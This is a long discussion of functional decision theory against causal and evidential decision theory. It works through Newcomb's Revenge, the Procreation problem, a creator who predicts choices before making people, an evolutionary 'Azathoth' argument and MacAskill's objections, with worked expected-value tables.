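Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022) gives a simpler example, Newcomb's Revenge, in which one-boxers do worse. As in the original Newcomb's problem, the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A demon has worked out what she would do in the *original* problem, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, but leaves it empty if she would take only one.

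Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including followers of FDT. If the demon is right, those who would take one box in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,000, and those who would take both leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz doesn't see why this is any less fair than Newcomb's problem, in which a demon gives the million to people disposed to take one box rather than to people disposed to take both.

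Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, Newcomb's Revenge differs from Newcomb's problem. The demon in Newcomb's Revenge pays people for what they would do in another problem, not in "the dilemma at hand". No decision about Newcomb's Revenge would fill the box, whereas according to FDT, deciding to take one box in Newcomb's problem would. Schwarz can reply that a follower of CDT sees no such difference, because in both cases the demon has already acted.

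The definition is also hard to apply to Procreation. A follower of FDT may count the father's dilemma as the dilemma at hand, because the same function received the same description both times, while a follower of CDT sees it as another man's dilemma from a generation ago.

Schwarz's example also bears on which disposition an agent would benefit from having. Suppose an agent will face each problem once, and the demon is right 99% of the time in both.

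| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 | $1,002,000 |

The two-boxer ends up $1,000 ahead. If Newcomb's problem were even slightly more common than Newcomb's Revenge, the one-boxer would do better on average. The comparison depends almost entirely on how often each problem occurs, and Schwarz says that nobody can know this without more information about the world.

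A reader replied in April 2023 that we do have such information. People constantly decide whether to trust others by judging their character, and they reward those who won't take advantage of that trust. The reader compared this to Newcomb's problem and said that demons who reward people for being disposed to grab everything are "(thankfully) rare". That seems true of ordinary life, and it is a good reason to want to be trustworthy. Schwarz answered that Newcomb-like problems may look common only because people assume utility is a simple matter of money, pleasure or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity, their reputation and the person they're dealing with, so they can have reason to cooperate without following FDT.

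The reader's reply does little for Procreation, where nobody reads the son's character before he is born.

### Was following CDT an option?

Omnizoid and Heighn argued over several posts about whether Procreation is fair. Heighn said that followers of FDT "can't possibly do better than procreating", given that their fathers followed FDT. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid replied that they could do better by following CDT and staying childless. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn answered that "Following CDT wasn't an option", because the son was choosing whether to have a child, not which decision theory to follow.

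Omnizoid agreed that this was the choice, but said the rational way to make it was to follow CDT, and that people who did so would be happy while those who followed Heighn's advice would be miserable. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*, Heighn said that omnizoid was only repeating an earlier point and dropped the subject.

Heighn is right that the son isn't choosing between theories, but the son can do what CDT recommends without adopting CDT. Staying childless is one of his two options, and he could choose it for any reason or none. Heighn needs to deny that the son could stay childless and still have been born. FDT implies that he probably couldn't, and CDT implies that he could. The exchange about whether "following CDT" was an option didn't address this.

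The exchange reflects a more general disagreement. Heighn claims that asking which type of agent you want to be is equivalent to asking how you should decide in a given situation. Heighn reasons that you can only do something by having a decision procedure that does it, which makes you the type of agent who does it. So an act is wise if and only if you should want to be the type of agent who does it.

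Omnizoid thinks Heighn assumes this equivalence without arguing for it, and offers counterexamples. If bands of people roamed the world beating up followers of FDT, it would be better not to follow FDT, but that wouldn't make FDT false. If a demon tortured only very rational people, people would be better off being irrational. Heighn could exclude these cases as unfair, since the punishment isn't for any particular act. But then the two questions are equivalent at most in fair problems, and the dispute about what "fair" means comes back.

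A benefit of being the type of person who performs an act isn't always a reason to perform it, even though anyone who performs the act is that type of person. Some of the benefits may come earlier and for other reasons. One reader of omnizoid's final post suggested replacing "rational" with "useful". On that reader's account, CDT is about what is most useful to do in a given situation, while theories like FDT are closer to being about which decision algorithm is most useful in general and what it would recommend. An algorithm can be useful to have even if it sometimes picks useless acts.

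Another reader, replying to an earlier post, dismissed the distinction, arguing that if FDT makes people better off on average and CDT only lets them write "look how rational I am" in their diaries, FDT clearly wins. This argument has some force in Newcomb's problem, but in Procreation we also have to ask which people the average includes.

### Looking for a neutral test

James, who commented on Schwarz's essay in October 2022, proposed treating thought experiments as *unit tests*, the small checks that programmers run on their code. Each decision theory would be a program that takes a problem and returns a strategy, and each problem would be a program that takes a strategy and returns a score. A theory passes if no other strategy would score higher than the one it returns. James claimed that FDT passes every test and that other theories don't. Schwarz replied that someone has to decide what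 counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails all the tests in his essay.

Whether FDT passes a programmed test of Procreation depends on how the programmer writes the father. In the original case, the father runs FDT and has a child 99% of the time. The strategy "have the child" then scores $99,000 and "stay childless" scores $990,000, so FDT fails. In Procreation*, the programmer runs the tested strategy in the father as well as the child. "Have the child" then scores $99,000 and "stay childless" scores $10,000, so FDT passes.

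A defender of FDT could ask the programmer to link the father to the son only when the son also runs FDT. But then the score would depend on which theory produced the strategy, and James's tests score only the strategy. Writing the problem as code is useful because it makes the assumptions explicit, but someone still has to choose them.

In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld argues that this difficulty is general and that, even in a single problem, there is no agreed way to measure whether one decision theory does better than another. He suspects that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory, because each plausible measure corresponds fairly directly to a plausible theory. Measuring how much utility an act causes favors CDT, while measuring how much utility to expect on learning that a person has performed the act favors EDT.

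The utilities of the outcomes in a decision problem can measure which theory does better when everyone agrees on which outcomes to compare. In Procreation*, everyone agrees that the happy life is worth $1,000,000, the miserable life $100,000 and non-existence nothing, but they still disagree about which theory does better.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further, denying that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. It compares the debate to arguments about the best programming language rather than arguments about the chemical structure of benzene. Programmers can have good reasons to prefer one language for a particular job, and an engineer might likewise have good reasons to prefer one theory for agents in a particular environment. Oesterheld's argument doesn't require anti-realism, because even if no neutral measure of success exists, one theory could still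 be correct for reasons unrelated to its followers' winnings.

Schwarz mentions representation theorems, like Joyce's, as one source of such reasons. Defenders of the standard theories appeal to these theorems, which start from simpler principles of rational preference. Schwarz would like Yudkowsky and Soares to say which of CDT's principles they reject and to prove a similar theorem for FDT.

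## A creator who predicts your choice before making you

The father in Procreation knows nothing about his son, so their choices match only if both happen to use the same theory. The connection is stronger in cases where a creator predicts what each possible person would do and makes only those who would do what he wants.

### The Prometheus problem

In HonoreDB's *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a wise and trustworthy being called Omega shows a woman two boxes with $100 in each. She may keep the contents of both boxes or only Box B. Omega makes the offer only once, and it has no other consequences. Before she chooses, he tells her that a god called Prometheus created her. Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos, and for each one he guessed how the resulting person would choose in this situation. If he guessed "only Box B", he made the embryo and implanted it in a human mother.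 If he guessed "both boxes", he filed the blueprint away. His guesses were very reliable but not perfect.

Both boxes contain $100 whatever Prometheus predicted. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction determines whether the opaque box contains a million dollars, but here it determines whether the woman exists.

HonoreDB gives no figures. Suppose Prometheus guesses right 99% of the time about both kinds of people, the woman's life is worth $1,000,000 to her without the money in the boxes, and never existing is worth 0. A follower of CDT can't affect what Prometheus did, and a follower of the usual EDT is already certain that she exists. Both of them make the same comparison and take both boxes:

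- one box: $1,000,100
- both boxes: $1,000,200

A follower of FDT takes one box, provided that Prometheus made his guess by working out what her decision function would return:

- output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,100 = $990,099
- output "both boxes": 0.01 × $1,000,200 = $10,002

She would take one box even if she didn't value existence for its own sake. If the rest of her life were worth exactly 0 to her, she would compare $99 for one box with $2 for both, because she has to exist to collect any money. She takes both boxes only if the rest of her life is worth less than about −$99 to her. If it is worth $1,000,000, she takes one box even if Prometheus's predictions are only 50.01% accurate.

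### Raising the price

Giving up $100 is a small sacrifice. In a comment on HonoreDB's post, ArisKatsaris wondered whether the people who took one box would still cooperate if Prometheus had made only the people he expected to choose "horrible self-mutilation" over a million dollars.

Omnizoid's version has a creator who is very likely to make people who will cut off their legs for no benefit. Commenting on *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn objected that this left out subjunctive dependence, without which FDT has no reason to recommend the amputation. In Heighn's more precise version, the creator can predict almost perfectly whether people will cut off their legs, and makes only those who will. Existing with legs is better than existing without them, which is better than not existing. Heighn accepts that a follower of FDT would cut off her legs.

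The 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a version without a creator. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates a sleeping woman to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her leg for no benefit. He wakes her only if he predicts that she would, and his predictions are right 99.9% of the time.

The sources give no values for these lives, so the values in the table are illustrative. "Comply" means doing what the creator or predictor wants.

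| Case | Accuracy | Life if she complies | Life if she refuses | FDT: comply | FDT: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-mutilation | 99.99% | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | $99,990 | $200 |
| Both legs | 99% | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $594,000 | $10,000 |
| The sleeper's leg | 99.9% | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $799,200 | $1,000 |

CDT and the usual EDT recommend refusing in every row, while FDT recommends complying. In the first row, a follower of FDT would mutilate herself even if that left her with a life worth only $201. She would refuse if it made her life worse than not existing, and one reader of HonoreDB's post made the same exception for sufficiently horrible demands.

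These results hold even if the creator is far from infallible. If the creator who wants people to cut off their legs were right only 70% of the time, the agent would compare $420,000 for complying with $300,000 for refusing, and would still cut off her legs.

The sleeper exists whether or not the predictor wakes her, so there is no puzzle about how never waking could be worse for her. Yet FDT's recommendation seems just as strange in her case as in the cases where the agent's existence is at stake. This suggests that the strangeness of Procreation doesn't come mainly from comparing a life with non-existence.

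### What changes without the father

Replacing the father with a creator removes artifax's regress of ancestors. Prometheus never faced the woman's choice, so her story doesn't need an earlier person who took one box.

The case also no longer depends on estimating how likely a father was to share his son's theory, because the storyteller can state how accurate the creator is. If the creator's predictions are perfect, nobody alive will refuse. One reader of *You're in Newcomb's Box* said they would take both boxes even if an omniscient Omega had made only one-boxers, and that if this contradicted the problem, the problem was paradoxical to begin with. But the problem is consistent as long as everyone Omega made takes one box, and the contradiction comes from adding a person who is certain to take both.

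The third change helps FDT. Schwarz's son gained nothing from being disposed to have children, because his father never examined his dispositions. Prometheus does examine an embryo's dispositions, so one that would grow into a one-boxer is much more likely to become a person. A causal decision theorist can agree that this disposition is useful and still think that the woman should take both boxes.

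Another reader of HonoreDB's post considered parents who have a child only because they expect it to do something repugnant. The reader thought that people might do better collectively by refusing, even if complying was better for each of them, because refusal would deter such parents. The same could be true of a creator who demands legs. If he wanted company and merely hoped for obedience, he might drop the demand once he saw that nobody would obey. Heighn's restatement rules this out because its creator makes only people he predicts will comply.

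### How the creator makes his prediction

HonoreDB doesn't explain how Prometheus guesses, and FDT's recommendation depends on his method. If he has only noticed that embryos with a certain gene usually grow into people who take one box, then the case is like the smoking lesion, as one reader pointed out, so a follower of FDT takes both boxes. She takes one box only if Prometheus worked out how she would reason.

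*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that this distinction shouldn't matter. In its example, one predictor in Newcomb's problem looks for a gene and another runs a simulation, and the two always make the same prediction. According to the essay, FDT recommends taking both boxes with the first predictor and one box with the second. But if two methods always agree, anyone who knows one prediction also knows the other. Suppose both predictors send a signal, and the first to arrive determines how much money is in the box. It would be odd if the player needed to know which signal arrived first to decide.

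A reader of the essay replied that FDT recommends taking both boxes in each case. The simulation always matches the gene, even when the player's actual choice doesn't, so its result depends on her genes and not on what FDT recommends to her. This reply works if the simulation would still have matched the gene had FDT recommended something else. If the two methods have matched every time only by coincidence, FDT does treat them differently, and the essay's objection stands.

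### Nothing left to gain

Once a creator has made someone, it seems too late for her to gain anything by complying. The full argument is:

1. She exists, and she knows it.
2. Nothing she does now can make it the case that she never existed.
3. So whatever she does, she gets a life, and her choice affects only how it goes.
4. It goes worse if she complies, and nobody else benefits.
5. So she should refuse.

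A reader of *You're in Newcomb's Box* illustrated this with a mother who has a child because she is 99.9% certain it will support the Boston Celtics. The child grows up to hate both her and the team. The reader thought it insane to say that the child must support the Celtics anyway if it values its existence. ArisKatsaris made a similar point about self-mutilation, writing that if Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, there may be 10,000 people who mutilate themselves for every one who takes the million, but adding, "I already know I'm like me".

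Defenders of FDT can reply that the same argument would justify taking both transparent boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the player can already see the million. This reply challenges only people who would take one box. One reader of HonoreDB's post came to favor leaving the $1,000, because people disposed to do so find a full box more often, but wasn't sure they could do it in practice.

The Prometheus problem avoids one objection to the transparent boxes. In some versions of the transparent boxes, the player has to be willing to take only Box B even if she sees that it is empty, and a reader found it absurd to commit to taking an empty box in order to make it full. Nobody in the Prometheus problem has to act on bad news like that, because the people who would receive it are never created.

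Another reader concluded instead from this that it is dangerous to update on one's own existence, because nobody can update on not existing. A player who looks into a box may learn that it is full or that it is empty, and before looking she should expect the two updates to balance out. Updating on existence only goes in one direction, but everyone who concludes that she exists is right. This asymmetry may show that updating on existence leads to worse policies, judged from before anyone was created, but it doesn't show that the woman is wrong about anything.

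A reader who tried to apply updateless decision theory, FDT's forerunner, at first concluded that it recommends taking both boxes. She reasoned that the theory maximizes utility for all copies of the agent who face the decision, which excludes any that Prometheus never made. She then wondered whether she should instead choose as if Prometheus, in another possible universe, were basing his decision on what she does in this one. In that case, she should take one box.

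Followers of FDT accept the first four steps but reject the last one, because they don't choose an act by comparing only the outcomes that are still possible given what they know.

### Inside the creator's head

Heighn argues that if the creator predicts the woman's choice by running her decision procedure, then her decision "is also made in the predictor's head" before he creates her. If the procedure had returned "refuse" in that run, he would not have created her. This argument doesn't require whatever runs the procedure in the creator's head to be a person, or the woman to have any doubt about who she is.

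This explains why FDT recommends complying, but it doesn't identify anything she gains by complying now. Omnizoid agrees that people's decisions influence whether the creator makes them, but still thinks they should refuse.

Some defenders make a stronger claim, that the woman may *be* the version of herself in Prometheus's head. He may still be deciding whether to create her, in which case her choice will determine whether he does. One reader of *You're in Newcomb's Box* understood the problem only after thinking of it this way.

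Even CDT can recommend that the woman comply if she takes seriously the possibility that she is a simulation. Suppose the creator who wants people to cut off their legs runs one simulation for each real person, and the woman thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real woman. Suppose also that she cares about the real woman as much as she cares about herself, and expects the real woman to comply too.

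- If she is the simulation, complying causes the creator to make a woman whose life is worth $600,000. The expected gain is 0.5 × $600,000 = $300,000.
- If she is the real woman, complying costs her $400,000. The expected loss is 0.5 × $400,000 = $200,000.

She cuts off her legs. On these assumptions, she complies whenever the probability that she is the simulation is greater than the share of a life's value she would give up. That share is 40% for the legs and 95% for the self-mutilation. The number of simulations the creator runs therefore matters. But where this reasoning works, it also works for followers of CDT, so it doesn't show that FDT is right where the two theories disagree.

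This reasoning requires the creator to predict her choice by simulating her. He might instead look at her genes or know her type, as someone might know what a friend will order in a restaurant. Another reader who had defended taking one box said that the simulation was only an example, and that Prometheus might use any rule of inference that accurately modeled the woman's decision. Such a rule is enough for FDT, but it leaves no simulated woman who could be confused with the real one.

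She must also be unable to tell which one she is. A reader of omnizoid's last reply to Heighn says much of the disagreement is about whether someone can be mistaken about existing in the real world. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious. The woman is conscious, so she knows she isn't the simulation.

One reader replied that this in effect denies that predictors are possible. Another said that if she can notice such a difference and it influences her choice, then the simulation predicts her choice poorly. That doesn't follow, because an unconscious simulation could go through the same steps, including "I am conscious, so I am real", and return "refuse". The prediction would be correct even though that step was false. So if people can know that they are conscious, the essay's stipulation rebuts the claim that she might be the simulation, but not Heighn's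 argument, which requires only that the same procedure run twice.

Without the stipulation, she has less evidence that she is real than she might think. To find out how she would choose after hearing Omega's story, Prometheus has to tell the simulation the same story. A reader of the essay made a similar point about MacAskill's bomb, where the predictor leaves a note with her prediction. The simulation has to see the note too, so the person reading it can't tell from it whether she is real. But Omega is supposed to be trustworthy, and he tells the woman that Prometheus *has* created her. If she can rely on that, she isn't the simulation. One reader who eventually saw the appeal of the simulation reply complained that nothing in HonoreDB's post had suggested it.

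Other defenders appeal to different versions of her instead of a simulation. According to *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, some say that the person facing MacAskill's bomb can help a vast number of other versions of herself, though there is no reason to think these exist. A reader of HonoreDB's post appealed to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which reality contains many branching universes, and argued that if the woman takes both boxes, Prometheus will have left her out of most of those universes. Someone replied that this might mean she exists less, "whatever that means", but she still exists, and that they personally didn't care about existing less frequently.

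### Caring about the real one

A woman who thinks she may be the simulation still needs a reason to care about the real woman. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* points out that decision theorists usually assume people are self-interested, so if she is the simulation, she cares about what happens to the simulation. Cutting off her simulated legs would hurt, and the creator might then switch her off and make somebody else. On that view, she should refuse whether she is simulated or real.

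The simulated woman might think of the real woman as a continuation of herself. One reader of *You're in Newcomb's Box* argued that a simulated person may want to go on existing in some other form, and would take one box for that reason. But Prometheus makes embryos, so the real woman would start her life from the beginning and wouldn't remember the simulation. She would be more like an identical twin born later than a survivor. Another reader didn't mind being switched off, and would take both boxes even if a simulation were running.

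A reader of the 2026 essay rejected self-interest of this kind. Even if they were simulated, they would want the version of themselves outside the simulation to be happy. They also thought that FDT, like every other decision theory, becomes somewhat incoherent for people who care only about whichever copy they happen to be.

In another reader's example, somebody copies a man and then offers one of the two a choice between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other. Before the copying, a selfish follower of CDT wants the chooser to give the other man two scoops, because he is equally likely to end up as either man and so expects one scoop on average instead of half a scoop. Afterwards, if he turns out to be the chooser, he takes the single scoop. He would have bound himself in advance to give it up, if he could. The sleeper could also bind herself if somebody told her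 about the predictor before she fell asleep, but the woman Prometheus made never had that chance.

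## Evolution in the place of the father

Prometheus is imaginary, but everyone has real ancestors who had children. In the second half of *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB replaces the god who picks embryos with natural selection, and argues that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should also try to have many descendants. HonoreDB asked readers to refute this argument, not to act on it.

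### The Azathoth argument

HonoreDB starts with how people explain useful things. Most people say a knife has a handle so that you can hold it without cutting yourself. Taken literally, this explains the making of the handle by something that happens later. The full explanation is that knife-makers chose a design they expected to be useful. People explain eyebrows the same way, by saying that they keep sweat out of your eyes, and in that case natural selection takes the place of the knife-maker.

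According to HonoreDB, people who take one box should read such answers more literally. They already say that box B contains a million dollars *because* they aren't going to take box A. In the same sense, they exist because they are going to have lots of children. HonoreDB calls natural selection Azathoth, after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favors genes whose carriers leave many descendants.
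2. You exist because your ancestors carried such genes and reproduced.
3. So your having children is related to your existence as taking one box is related to the million dollars.
4. If you would take one box to get the million, you should have children to get your existence.

HonoreDB concludes that you should weigh a lower chance of having existed against whatever else you value, not that reproduction outweighs everything else. But even this conclusion is repugnant, because cheating, rape and murder can also increase the number of a person's descendants.

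It isn't clear what someone who accepts the argument should do. A reader asked whether to copy the behavior that worked for our ancestors or do whatever would work now. HonoreDB hedged, saying that the first would mean obeying base desires and the second might mean engineering a virus that turns the next generation into your clones. Another reader suggested having plenty of sex and using contraception, since evolution hasn't had time to adjust to birth control. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts a specific act, but it is hard to say which act natural selection is supposed to have predicted.

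### Selection without prediction

Several readers objected to the third step. They argued that natural selection depends only on what has already worked, so staying childless can't make it less likely that you were born. One added that evolution contains no model of you and no computation similar to yours, but granted that your parents might have made a similar decision, which is the situation in Procreation.

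HonoreDB replied that a predictor doesn't need a mind. In HonoreDB's example, Omega looks for the past player who most resembles you, and fills box B if and only if that player took one box. HonoreDB thought you should still take one box if enough money was at stake.

HonoreDB is right that FDT doesn't require a predictor with a mind, since the outputs of two calculators can depend on the same sum. But the past player's choice depends on your decision function only if she reasoned the same way you do. Natural selection doesn't reason, so at most some of your ancestors meet this condition.

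Another reader imagined a god who offers everyone two boxes and always puts $1,000,000 in box B, because he predicts that everyone will leave box A. Box A contains a white elephant that most people would rather not have, but you value it at $1,000. The god is right about almost everybody, but you should still take both boxes, because he would have filled box B whatever you decided. Similarly, most people have children because they want them. Someone who doesn't want them can be an exception without this implying anything about his parents.

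*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* makes the more modest claim that situations like Parfit's hitchhiker favored ancestors who would do certain things even when they could no longer benefit from them, and that we now experience those acts as things we should do. This could be true even if the Azathoth argument fails, and it would explain why people feel obliged to do something without implying that they are less likely to have been born if they don't do it.

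### Genes and decisions

One reader compared the argument to the smoking lesion problem. Defying your evolutionary drives corresponds to smoking, and genes that encourage defiance correspond to the lesion. People with those genes were less likely to be born, but defying your drives doesn't give you the genes. A theory that recommends smoking should therefore recommend defiance.

Another reader thought the lesion was different because it works through an urge, and once you have felt the urge, your decision gives you no more evidence about the lesion. Whether your genes get passed on, however, depends on your final decision, as the money does in Newcomb's problem. The reply was that your decision affects whether you pass on your genes, but not whether your ancestors passed them on to you.

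Someone then imagined a gene, G, that affects how people decide about children. If G makes people decide against having children, your ancestors with G had none, and you don't exist. So by deciding against children, you would in a sense change what G did in your ancestors. The reply was that G could discourage people from having children without stopping everyone, and that any living carrier's ancestors must be people it didn't stop.

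That reply relies on the fact that you exist, which a follower of FDT leaves out of the calculation. A better reply for her is that G is one influence on how people reason, not a decision function, and two people with G can reason very differently. If G completely determined how its carriers reasoned about children, and they all faced the same choice with the same information, FDT would treat their decisions as linked.

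### When parents and children match 95% of the time

Another reader used numbers to test whether parents can stand in for a predictor. Suppose a predictor in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem is right 95% of the time:

- one box: 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $0 = $950,000
- both boxes: 0.95 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $1,001,000 = $51,000

(The reader got $50,950 for both boxes, having left out the extra $1,000 that comes with a full box.)

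Nothing changes if the predictor copies the choice of the person most similar to you, and the two of you agree 95% of the time. Suppose that evolution copies your parents' choice about whether to have children ("one-boxing"), and that children choose as their parents did 95% of the time. If half of all couples one-box, the chance that your parents did is 95% given that you one-box, and 5% given that you don't.

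But you exist, and you wouldn't if your parents hadn't one-boxed. Given your existence, the probability that they one-boxed is 1, whatever you choose:

| What you take into account | Chance your parents one-boxed if you one-box | Chance they one-boxed if you two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 95% match | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The match and your existence | 1 | 1 |

Your existence *screens off* your choice from your parents' choice: once you know you exist, your own choice gives you no further information about theirs. The million is certainly in the box, so you get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. Most people take one box because they resemble their parents, but the 5% who take both get $1,000 more.

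This refutes the Azathoth argument for a follower of the usual EDT. A follower of CDT didn't need a refutation, since nothing he does affects his parents' choice. But another reader pointed out that the same reasoning would lead you to take both boxes when you can see the million. FDT recommends taking one, so its followers need a different answer.

FDT's recommendation depends on why parents and children match. If the 95% and 5% chances of having been born both reflect a shared decision function, then with the usual values from Procreation, a follower of FDT compares 0.95 × $100,000 = $95,000 for having a child with 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000 for staying childless, and has the child. If the chances reflect only inherited temperament, her decision makes no difference to her chance of having been born, and she stays childless.

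### Ancestors who never heard the argument

Parents and children can reason alike about most things without ever having considered the Azathoth argument. That argument isn't why your ancestors had children, so evolution never had the chance to favor people who accept it. A reader compared making a deal with evolution to trying to buy a great product you've just thought of and finding that nobody sells it because you are the first to have the idea.

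The same reader described a planet where the argument probably would work. Conditions there stay nearly identical for an enormous number of generations, and no generation can leave a message for the next. A person on that planet could expect that a great many ancestors had asked the same question with the same information. People on Earth, by contrast, grow up in conditions quite unlike those of their ancestors.

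HonoreDB had expected this objection and suggested describing the choice more abstractly. Your ancestors hadn't read the post, but they could have talked themselves out of having children, and ideas against reproduction have existed throughout history.

Abstraction makes it easier to find a function that you share with your ancestors, but harder to show that they gave it the same input. Suppose everyone in your family computes "do whatever will make you happiest". Your great-grandmother wanted children, so for her the function returned "have children". Children would make you miserable, so for you it returns "stay childless". Although you both computed the same function, you can't infer her result from yours because your inputs differed.

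One reader thought the argument would not start to work in the distant future even if many people learned of it, because nobody has a reason to accept it unless many earlier people already did. But if several generations accepted it by mistake, their descendants might have a good reason to accept it, like the later men in the line of fathers where nobody knows his place in it.

### Which function does a brain compute?

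MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is often no fact of the matter about whether two people compute the same function. He imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country that puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when the ordinary one wouldn't. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4. If "−" means "negative" in the foreign country, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, but if it means "positive", both calculators do the same thing in different notation.

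According to MacAskill, the physical process alone doesn't determine which algorithm a calculator is running, because that depends on how people interpret its display. Whether a predictor ran your algorithm would then also depend on interpretation, and so would FDT's recommendation.

Heighn gives three replies in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*. The first is that FDT is about functions, not algorithms. Quicksort and counting sort, for example, are different algorithms that compute the same function, sorting a list. The second is that what a calculator computes can't depend on how people interpret its display, because different people can interpret it differently. Heighn concludes that the two calculators compute different functions. The third is that they still depend on a shared "subfunction", because the foreign calculator has to work out the ordinary answer before it can reverse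 the sign.

One reader asked why we shouldn't instead say that the ordinary calculator works out −4 and drops the sign. Another answered that the direction doesn't matter, because each display determines the other.

A follower of FDT can use any known link between two outputs, even if the outputs are always opposites. Suppose a contrary son runs his father's reasoning and always reverses the result. If he stays childless, his father had a child, so the son exists and is happy, which is worth $1,000,000 to him. If he has a child, his father had none, so the son never exists, which is worth nothing. FDT therefore recommends staying childless.

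Heighn's second reply is less convincing, because it assumes there is a fact about what a machine computes apart from any interpretation, which MacAskill denies. MacAskill adds that on most accounts of computation, a process runs an algorithm if there is some way of matching its physical states to the algorithm's steps. There are usually many ways to do this. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the son's reasoning, and then he would have to imagine the economy changing along with his decision.

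A defender of FDT needs a rule that excludes such contrived matches. One tentative suggestion is to allow only translations that somebody can state without first looking up the results. For example, suppose two programming languages are the same except that capital and small letters have swapped roles. It is easy to prove that translating a program from one to the other never changes what it does. By contrast, matching a man's thoughts to share prices would probably require knowing both in advance. This rule would handle the foreign calculator.

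### When a correlation becomes a prediction

MacAskill's other objection is that FDT treats correlations and predictions very differently, although there is no sharp line between them. Suppose a physical condition S makes people tend to take one box and also causes money to be in box B. FDT treats S like the lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that another person checks whether you have S and puts the money in box B if you do. MacAskill assumes that FDT will now recommend taking one box, because someone is making a prediction, and he thinks it is arbitrary for a go-between to matter so much.

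He also imagines S gradually becoming more complicated until it is a full predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking one, which he finds very implausible.

Heighn replies that the go-between makes no difference, because she isn't computing your decision function. This seems right, and it explains why evolution isn't a predictor in the sense that FDT requires. But MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting people don't involve computing their decision functions. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. If FDT recommends two-boxing in all such cases, it loses much of the appeal of one-boxing, which never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

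Heighn responds to the gradual series by arguing that small changes often switch the best choice. For example, taking both boxes becomes better if a predictor's accuracy drops just below some threshold.

With the usual amounts of money, that threshold is 50.05%. At that accuracy, both choices are worth $500,500, so someone who chooses wrongly when the accuracy is slightly above or below it loses almost nothing. MacAskill's jump is much larger. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing goes from being $1,000 worse to being $979,000 better when the link changes from a mere correlation to a shared function.

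In Procreation, the son's uncertainty about his father's reasoning removes the jump. The value of staying childless falls steadily as r rises, so the advice switches only where both options are worth the same. But if the son knew every detail of his father's reasoning, the jump would return unless subjunctive dependence itself came in degrees, and FDT has no agreed way to measure those degrees.

### Similar but not identical

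A father and son are never exact copies. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that even slight differences are enough to break the link FDT relies on between two agents' decisions. Nobody can follow a decision theory perfectly, so people use estimates and rules of thumb. Two people who both try to follow FDT will approximate it in different ways, and so will compute different functions. One's decision is still evidence about the other's, since both are trying to follow the same theory. But if one approximation had a different output, the other's output wouldn't necessarily change.

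FDT would then recommend defecting against a near-twin. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an FDT agent cooperates because the other agent runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. The LessWrong essay objects that nobody has explained why a close approximation is enough. It favors an evidential version of updateless decision theory, which needs only a strong enough correlation.

A defender of FDT could try to measure similarity by correlation, so that the father's function is linked to the son's to the extent that the son's output is evidence about the father's. But then FDT becomes a form of updateless EDT, and implies that people shouldn't smoke in the lesion case. Counting only correlations between algorithms doesn't avoid this problem. A program could check whether a woman has the lesion and, if she does, damage her health and make her more likely to smoke. The program is an algorithm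 whose output is correlated with her decision, but she still has no reason to give up smoking.

FDT needs a link that is looser than identity but stricter than correlation. It must determine whether a man's brother would have decided differently if the man's function had returned something else, and it isn't obvious that this question has an answer. Problems can arise even between people who start out the same. Suppose a man who was psychologically identical to you until today defects against you. If your functions are still the same, FDT seems to recommend cooperating, since he would do what you do. But he has defected, so if you cooperate, your functions weren't the same, and you should have defected.

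*Notes on can you control the past* imagines Omicron, Omega's little sister, who can't predict what you would draw but can easily predict whether you would take one box. She may well have a copy in her head of how you decide simple problems, though not a copy of *you*. Similarly, two calculators might round long decimals differently and still compute 2 + 2 the same way. A father and son could have different tastes and memories, and approximate FDT differently in hard cases, but still reason identically about Procreation if they both reduced it to the same few facts.

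### A real father and son

In a comment on HonoreDB's post, Wei Dai guessed that updateless decision theory gives the same advice as standard theories about most human decisions, including whether to have children. He thought that the logical correlations between ordinary people were "probably pretty low", but said that this was only an intuition and that he didn't know how to do the calculations. The wiki page *Application of functional updateless timeless decision theory to everyday life* also records his comment.

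With the usual values, and if all other fathers have children, FDT recommends having a child in Procreation only if r, the chance that the father shared his son's choice and theory, is above 0.9. For a rough estimate of r, suppose that 5% of fathers expected a child to make them miserable, and that 2% of those reasoned as FDT recommends, whether or not they had a name for it. Then r is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so having the child is worth $100,000 and staying childless $999,000. With r this low, FDT would recommend having the child only if it reduced the value of the son's $1,000,000 life by less than $1,000.

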